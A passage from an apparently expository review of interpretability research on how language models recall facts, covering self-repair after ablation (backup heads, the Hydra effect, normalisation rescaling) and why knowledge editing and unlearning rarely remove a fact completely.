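In self-repair, the experimenter only damages part of the model, and the rest then behaves differently without further intervention. The best-studied example involves copying a name rather than recalling a stored fact. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found three attention heads in GPT-2 small that are mainly responsible for copying the right name in sentences about two people, where the answer is "Mary" if John is the one giving something away. They called these heads name movers. They disabled them by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences containing unrelated names, which removes the identity of the name but preserves the grammar. The lead of "Mary" over "John" in the model's output scores fell by only 5%.

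The researchers then looked for heads that directly affected the answer after the knockout and called the eight with the strongest effects "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of these closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two tended to copy "John". Some of the backups therefore seem to have other functions in an intact model.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a systematic way to find backup heads. The method measures how much ablating each head changes the model's output, first in the intact model and again after the name movers are removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking recovered the eight documented backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method using only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed sixteen other sets of three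 heads, matched to the name movers for the damage caused, the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

In these experiments, removing the name movers reduced the lead of the right name from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups' initial contribution of 0.57 means they were at least partly active in the normal run, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. This would be expected if the pathways are parallel but not additive, with each mattering more when the other is missing.

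To check that the increase causes the recovery, they removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they held the eight heads that their own method ranked highest, so the heads on the 2022 list probably don't account for all of the repair.

Some of the recovery comes from heads that suppress names. In GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 lower the scores of names they attend to. The same heads lowered the score of the copied word "Google" in Ortu and colleagues' study. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured each later head's contribution before and after removing the name movers, then divided its change by the total change. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair. They contribute by suppressing "Mary" less when the name movers no longer promote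 it.

### The Hydra effect

The Hydra effect is the tendency of later layers to partly compensate when an earlier layer is disrupted during factual recall. McGrath and colleagues measured it by replacing one layer's output at the final position and adding up the resulting changes in every later layer's direct effect on the answer's logit. For example, if an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of "Italy" and later layers add 1.4 more than before when that contribution is lost, the logit falls by only 0.6.

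Compensation was strongest when the researchers ablated middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. For attention layer 23 of 32, compensation was nearly proportional to the direct effect, and a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Compensation was incomplete on average for every layer after the thirteenth, so ablating these layers still lowered the logit.

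Later layers compensated for the lost logit in two ways. In some examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer's logit while the other attention layers hardly changed. After the researchers ablated layer 18, for instance, layer 20 took over part of its role. Several late MLP layers also normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer stopped promoting that answer. McGrath and colleagues call this normal lowering erasure. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early, and by layer 23 almost all of it came from reduced erasure.

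After an ablation, the "Italy" logit can recover because another layer promotes "Italy" more strongly or because layers that normally subtract from the logit subtract less. The first means the model has another way to promote "Italy", whereas the second doesn't require any component to compute "Italy" again. An ablation that measures only the final logit can't distinguish these cases.

### Single heads on ordinary text

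A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on up to a million tokens of The Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, and ran similar tests on GPT-2 and Llama models. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

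self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

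One of the mechanisms they found requires no change in any head or MLP layer, because it comes from the same shift in the final normalisation's divisor that makes direct logit attribution inexact. The output of a head that favours the right token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing that output therefore tends to shorten the stream and shrink the divisor, which scales up the remaining contributions and helps offset the loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens tested, and on every token when the researchers replaced the head's output with zeros.

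This rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. The researchers consider the figure rough because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating. In places they also describe it as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. In the name-moving task, repair occurs even without rescaling. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase and became easier to distinguish from other heads.

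Rushing and Nanda also traced the reduced erasure to individual neurons in the final MLP layer, looking at the tokens where that layer repaired the most. In most cases, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the ablation. A few such neurons could account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, one neuron out of 11,008 often made up for at least a tenth of a particular head's direct effect. However, the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes largely cancelled out, so the few strong neurons are only part of the mechanism.

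### Opposition in undamaged runs

Erasure suggests that some of what looks like a response to damage is already present in the intact model, and two papers from autumn 2026 support this. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly against the layer before it, most strongly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If two such layers write vectors of equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

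When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer should therefore also remove much of the correction that follows it, which would look like repair in an ablation experiment. This can't explain every case, because GPT-2 has backup heads but shows no such pattern between neighbouring layers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested more directly whether components switch on after damage or follow a fixed rule all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, pairing each true statement with a matching false one that had a different attribute. One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a range of values instead of deleting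 them, and labelled each value with a dose λ, where 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the other statement in the pair, and 0 is halfway between.

They then measured how much each later component supported the verdict, E, at each dose. A component that switches on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. A component with a fixed response to the core would follow a straight line,

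E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. Suppose that own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the normal run the component contributes −1, so it works against the verdict. At the halfway point it contributes 0.5. An experimenter who compares only these two runs would see a component come to the rescue, although its response to the core never changed.

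The researchers tested 81 downstream directions (neurons and similar units inside heads and MLP layers), and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights, and positive for the other 16. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at other doses between −1 and 1 fairly well, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change they checked, which suggests that its role varies a lot with the task and the ablation method.

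Differences in dose also help to explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to 0 is a dose of −3 from the midpoint of 3, well past its value on the false statement. For another pair of statements, zero could be a much milder or more extreme dose. Zero ablation therefore perturbs prompts by different amounts, so a component whose response to dose has a fixed slope will seem to repair unpredictably.

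Ahmad and colleagues argue that this accounts for self-repair in general, which goes further than their evidence. The study covers one kind of question at one token position, and they chose directions whose weights relate to words for truth and falsity. Judging whether a statement is true also differs from completing it, although both use the same kind of knowledge. Their test of the heads in the GPT-2 small name-moving task is more persuasive, because other researchers had described that case as a backup system. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the linear rule, all with negative slopes, but the other three didn't fit it.

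### Learned function or by-product

Wang and colleagues guessed in 2022 that GPT-2 learned to keep backups because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards robustness to missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. They conjectured that a similar pressure could arise because weight updates sometimes break a component by accident, and training then favors models that still work. They also noted that robustness to a kind of damage that never happens in use looks like a waste of parameters.

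Rushing and Nanda give more support to a different possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines a draft answer in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. This overlap is useful in normal runs because different heads can act on different prompts, and self-repair is a side effect.

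Some of their observations fit this hypothesis well. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. The researchers also found heads that respond to their own output. Adding three times the output of one head in GPT-2 medium to its own input reduced its push towards the right token, as one would expect if the output partly signalled that the work was already done. However, other heads pushed harder when they received their own output, and heads that copy from earlier repetitions in the text didn't seem to have backups. The researchers consider the hypothesis speculative.

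Overall, the evidence better supports the view that self-repair is a by-product. Rescaling is a consequence of the architecture, and the fixed slopes show that a component can look like a backup without detecting any damage. Layers do learn to correct their neighbours, since this tendency was absent in OLMo 7B 5% of the way through pre-training and visible by 21%. But the correction occurs on nearly every token of ordinary text, so its purpose can't be to handle ablations. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, training would favour the correction for its effect in normal runs, and the apparent repair would follow when an experimenter removes the candidate features.

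The backup heads are the least settled case, because some of them seem able to take over a task. Gong and colleagues found that these heads contributed more as more name movers were removed. This fits a fixed response better than a switch, but removing one, two and then three heads gives only a few data points. In factual recall, one could test this by gradually weakening and strengthening a subject head's contribution towards "Italy" and measuring the later heads at each step. If the later heads' contribution rose in a straight line as the subject head's was weakened, and fell along the same line as it was strengthened, that would suggest a fixed response. If the later heads changed only after the subject head's contribution had fallen below some level, that would be better evidence of a real backup.

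## Why disabling one pathway rarely removes a fact

After disabling one pathway to "Italy", an experimenter often finds that the model still answers "Italy", only with less confidence. What researchers know about factual recall suggests an argument for why this happens:

1. Several pathways raise the logit of the right answer.
2. When one of them is missing, the others often still put the right answer ahead of its competitors.
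3. Later components make up part of the loss.
4. Disabling one pathway therefore weakens a fact without deleting it.

There is good evidence that several pathways contribute to recalling a fact. When an experimenter disables some of them, the rest may still produce the answer, depending on how much was disabled. Whether the fact counts as removed also depends on what one means by removal.

### An invented sum with three pathways

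The table adds a third pathway, through mixed heads, to the invented logits used earlier for the Colosseum prompt. The percentages again come from a softmax over these three tokens alone.

| Pathway | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of Italy without this pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 3 | 3 | 0 | 72% |
| Relation | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 81% |
| Mixed | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Sum | 7 | 3.5 | 3 | (95% with all three) |

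Italy remains the model's top prediction whichever pathway is disabled, but Spain's probability rises to 26% without the subject pathway, and Rome's rises to 18% without the relation pathway.

Italy remains the top answer when any one pathway is disabled because no pathway supplies its whole lead over Rome or Spain. Italy leads Rome by 3.5, with 2 from the relation pathway, 1.5 from the mixed pathway and nothing from the subject pathway. It leads Spain by 4, with 3 from the subject pathway, 1.5 from the mixed pathway and −0.5 from the relation pathway. Disabling a pathway puts a rival first only if that pathway supplies more than the whole lead over that rival.

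This can easily happen with fewer pathways. In the earlier sum without mixed heads, both pathways raised Italy's logit, but neither alone was enough to rank Italy first. The second premise therefore doesn't follow from the first, and one has to test it by experiment.

### Removing whole mechanisms from Pythia-2.8b

In the most direct check, Chughtai and colleagues ablated the direct path from each of the four mechanisms at the final position, so later components could not compensate.

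A loss of L means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of e^(−L) (the geometric mean over prompts). For sports, the full model's loss of 0.68 corresponds to a probability of 51%. Without the MLP layers, the loss rises to about 3.97, which corresponds to 2%. The table converts all the results in this way.

| Relation | Full model | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
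|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 51% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| is in the country of | 60% | 17% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| has the capital city of | 24% | 9% | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| plays in the league called the | 21% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| is a professor at the university of | 54% | 24% | 2% | 33% | 0.6% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 20% | 1% | 17% | 7% | 1% |
| is a product by the company of | 47% | 20% | 0.6% | 16% | 7% |
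| is from the country of | 31% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

The loss rose in all 32 cases, by 11% to 714%. This is good evidence that several mechanisms contribute to the answer, at least for these relations.

The results give much weaker support to the idea that the remaining mechanisms can produce the answer. In three quarters of the cases, the typical probability fell to 10% or less, whereas the probability in the invented sum never fell below 72%. The result for the sports subject heads is closest to the invented case, probably because most of the strongest heads for that relation are mixed heads, which also read the subject.

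Percentage rises in loss can mislead because they depend heavily on the starting loss. In the invented sum, disabling the subject pathway raises the loss by about 600%, from 0.05 to 0.34, but Italy still has a probability of 72%. In Pythia-2.8b, disabling the relation heads raises the loss for countries by a similar percentage, but leaves the right answer with a probability of only 2%.

A model can give the right answer a low probability and still rank it first. The full model gives the right macronutrient a typical probability of only 20%, yet across the dataset it usually ranks the right answer first. A few bad prompts can also pull this kind of average down sharply, and each relation in the table has only 6 to 15 prompts. If five prompts out of six stayed at 50% and the sixth fell to 0.001%, the typical probability would be about 8%. Still, typical probabilities of 1 or 2% are hard to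 reconcile with a model that keeps giving the right answer on most prompts.

Each ablation also removed many components at once, either a whole class of heads or every MLP layer at the final position. The claim that a fact survives the loss of a pathway is safest when the pathway is a single head or layer, and doubtful when it includes every component that has a particular function.

Self-repair should make an ordinary ablation less damaging than these figures suggest. The argument doesn't depend on it, though, because an answer that is still ahead doesn't need repairing. Some kinds of repair also can't bring back an answer that has fallen behind. If only the relation pathway remains in the invented sum, Spain leads Italy by 0.5, and normalisation that scaled up all the remaining logits by 30% would only widen that lead to 0.65. Niwa and colleagues found no compensation at all for the two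 pathways that carry a year to the final position.

### What counts as removal

Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of "Italy" from 60% to 17%. If any fall in probability counts as partial removal, the experimenter has removed much of the fact, and every ablation in the table is at least a partial success.

One could instead require the model's top answer to change. This is closer to what people mean when they say that a model no longer knows something, but the result then also depends on the logits of the other answers. In the invented sum, if the relation pathway gave Spain 4 instead of 2.5, the full model would still answer "Italy". Disabling the subject pathway would then put Spain first, although Italy's logit would fall by the same amount as before.

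By the strictest standard, a fact is removed only if nobody can recover it by rephrasing the question or retraining the model a little. Removing the attention heads at the final position falls far short of this, because the early MLP layers still add "Italy" to the subject's representation, and a differently worded question might use other heads to read it.

This last standard matters most for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain information, such as personal data or dangerous knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that erase knowledge from the weights from those that only hide it, and note that attacks on supposedly unlearned models often recover the information. Retraining can be a misleading test because it might teach the model the fact again. Experimenters can avoid this problem by retraining on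 half of the removed facts and testing the other half. If the model also recovers the facts left out of retraining, the information was probably still in the model.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If a fact were stored in one place, finding that place should show where to change it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing this way when they designed ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to the second matrix of one MLP layer. For example, an edit might make a model output "Sweden" as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

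Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between the two steps on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact separately, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They then edited the fact at various layers and measured success by

rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer before the edit and p′ is its probability afterwards. A score of 1 means that the edit worked completely. If causal tracing finds the right place to edit, layers with a large tracing effect for a fact should also have high rewrite scores for it.

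At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, the correlation between tracing effects and rewrite scores was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures make the mismatch look a little larger than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, tracing has little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7% may come from failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to deleting a fact. Averaged over all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, which left more for tracing to explain. Tracing still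 added at most 3.2 percentage points. The mismatch therefore seems real, at least for short English prompts in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Since information builds up over the layers, an edit at one layer could override information from others.

In the additive picture, this would work because an edit can add a new push without removing any of the old ones. Adding 5 to Spain's logit in the invented sum gives Spain 8 and Italy 7, so Spain wins with 73% probability while all three pathways to Italy are intact. It hardly matters where the extra push enters the model, as long as it reaches the logits. Chughtai and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that ROME may do something like this by inserting a "loud" fact. If so, changing an answer is much easier than deleting one, and a successful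 edit is weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026) suggests a different explanation, that an edit succeeds when it changes a stage the subject's vector has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. This fits the finding that the answer depends on the subject's vector even when the layers that compute the vector vary. But the paper's experiments reroute computations and don't edit any weights. The explanation also doesn't easily explain ROME's success at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers. In the two newer models in the 2026 study, the subject's vector was typically complete by layer 5 or 8, so an edit as late as layer 25 would more plausibly override the old answer than interrupt its computation. Both explanations could be right, for different layers. One way to test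 this would be to compare edits to the layers on a fact's minimal path with edits to the layers that path skips.

### Unlearning at the lookup layers

An edit may change a model's answer to the original prompt without removing the old fact, so a changed answer is poor evidence that the fact is gone. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) examined what survives an edit, comparing two ways of choosing which weights to change. The first uses causal tracing and similar methods to select components by their effect on the output. The second selects the MLP layers that look up the fact and add it to the subject's vector.

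Their main test used 1,567 athletes and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They picked 16 or 64 athletes and trained the model to give each a wrong sport, while training it to keep the other athletes' sports and its ability to predict ordinary text. Only the selected weights could change, and both methods had the same number of them. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to predict the sport from the model's activations and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly.

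The researchers then tried to recover the original sports. Only the edits at the lookup layers carried over meaningfully when the prompt changed from sentence completion to multiple choice. After edits guided by causal tracing, a classifier could still read the original sport from early layers with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. Editing the lookup layers reduced this accuracy more than any other method did.

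They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

These results fit other findings about the pathways. Subject heads, mixed heads and the heads that copy subject information onto the relation tokens all read from the enriched subject representation. Changing the lookup can therefore weaken several pathways at once, whereas changing the heads that extract the sport leaves the sport in that representation, where other components can still read it. Guo and colleagues found that edits guided by causal tracing changed a larger proportion of the extraction components than of the lookup layers.

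The relearning result is limited, though, because the methods differed in relearning on only one task. Another task changed the sport of every basketball player (or every baseball or football player) to golf. Retraining on half of the players then restored the original sport for the other half regardless of which weights had changed, which isn't surprising because they all share one answer. On a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered almost nothing for any method. The figures of 63% and 20% therefore rest on small groups of athletes and three possible sports. On the varied facts, the lookup edits still held up best under multiple-choice questions and paraphrases.

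Guo and colleagues' results don't really conflict with those of Hase and colleagues, though Guo and colleagues present their work as a reply to the claim that localisation is no use for editing. Both found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. Hase and colleagues measured whether the new answer appeared, while Guo and colleagues also measured whether the old one survived, which a method can greatly affect without changing whether the new answer appears.

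Editing the lookup layers may also leave some recall intact. Nief and colleagues found that late layers at the final position can sometimes produce a newly learned fact from the subject's identity alone, without an enriched subject representation. Changing early MLP layers wouldn't necessarily disable that pathway. The lookup also spans several layers, so the success of these edits isn't evidence that a single layer stores a fact.

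### One component or several

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed evidence on how much of a model must be disabled to remove a fact. The clearest evidence that disabling a single component can be enough comes from the entity cells described earlier, although suppressing one didn't always impair recall. These neurons come before the pathways divide, so several pathways might depend on the same neuron.

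Disabling many components can have a surprisingly small effect on recall. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers, heads and neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were more active in recall than in reasoning. Disabling the recall components reduced accuracy by about 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling a random set of the same size reduced accuracy on both by 2%.

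The experiment is too small to strongly support the idea that recall is hard to remove. It had only 30 recall questions, so a fall of 15% is four or five questions. One asked for the capital of France, which a model probably recalls more robustly than most facts. Fartale and colleagues also chose the components from activity at the last token of the prompt, so they could easily have missed the layers that load facts onto the subject. Niwa and colleagues found a much larger effect when they ablated relation-sensitive heads in models of similar size, so the choice of components seems to matter more than their number.

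Unlearning experiments support this. *KUDA* (2026) compared unlearning at different layers and found a much better balance between forgetting the target and keeping other abilities at layers where the MLP had a strong causal effect on recall than at layers where attention had the stronger effect. The paper also argues for changing a run of consecutive layers, since skipping some may disrupt how later layers use the result. Unlearning at deeper layers didn't give better results.

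Facts also differ in how hard they are to remove. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that examples that were easier to unlearn relied on short interactions in the early to middle part of the model, while harder ones relied on longer pathways that ended close to the output. The difference was stable across unlearning methods, so it seems to come partly from how the model computes the answer. An ablation that removes one fact may therefore not remove another.

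Changing more weights can damage other abilities, because the same weights usually serve other purposes. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues that most methods fail because they disrupt general representations that harmful and harmless abilities share, which a little further training restores. Its own method leaves these shared representations alone and targets those specific to the unwanted facts. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, it reports more than 30 times the robustness of earlier methods with a thirtieth of the disruption. Such a large gain reported by a method's own developers needs independent confirmation, but a related result supports the reasoning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models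 that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate from the rest balanced forgetting and retaining better under all three algorithms.

All these studies have to infer where the model stores a fact. Two attribution methods might agree only because they make the same mistake, so one can't be used to verify the other. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding the location in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included invented people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licences. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights that they had set aside for the purpose. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them.

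Current unlearning methods did well when judged by the model's answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. When Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights a simple method should change, it erased the information more thoroughly than the best existing methods and resisted those attacks. The right weights were scattered across nearly all the layers, so even this precise removal changed more than one component.

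The experiment shows that precise removal can work when a fact has a known and limited location, but it's less clear that ordinary facts have one. Nothing in normal training confines a fact like the Colosseum's country to 5% of the weights, and the fact may appear in thousands of different training texts. These models also learned facts easily in randomly chosen weights, which supports Hase and colleagues' suggestion that a fact could be in many places. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that targeting the weights picked out by localisation methods didn't explain whether unlearning succeeded.
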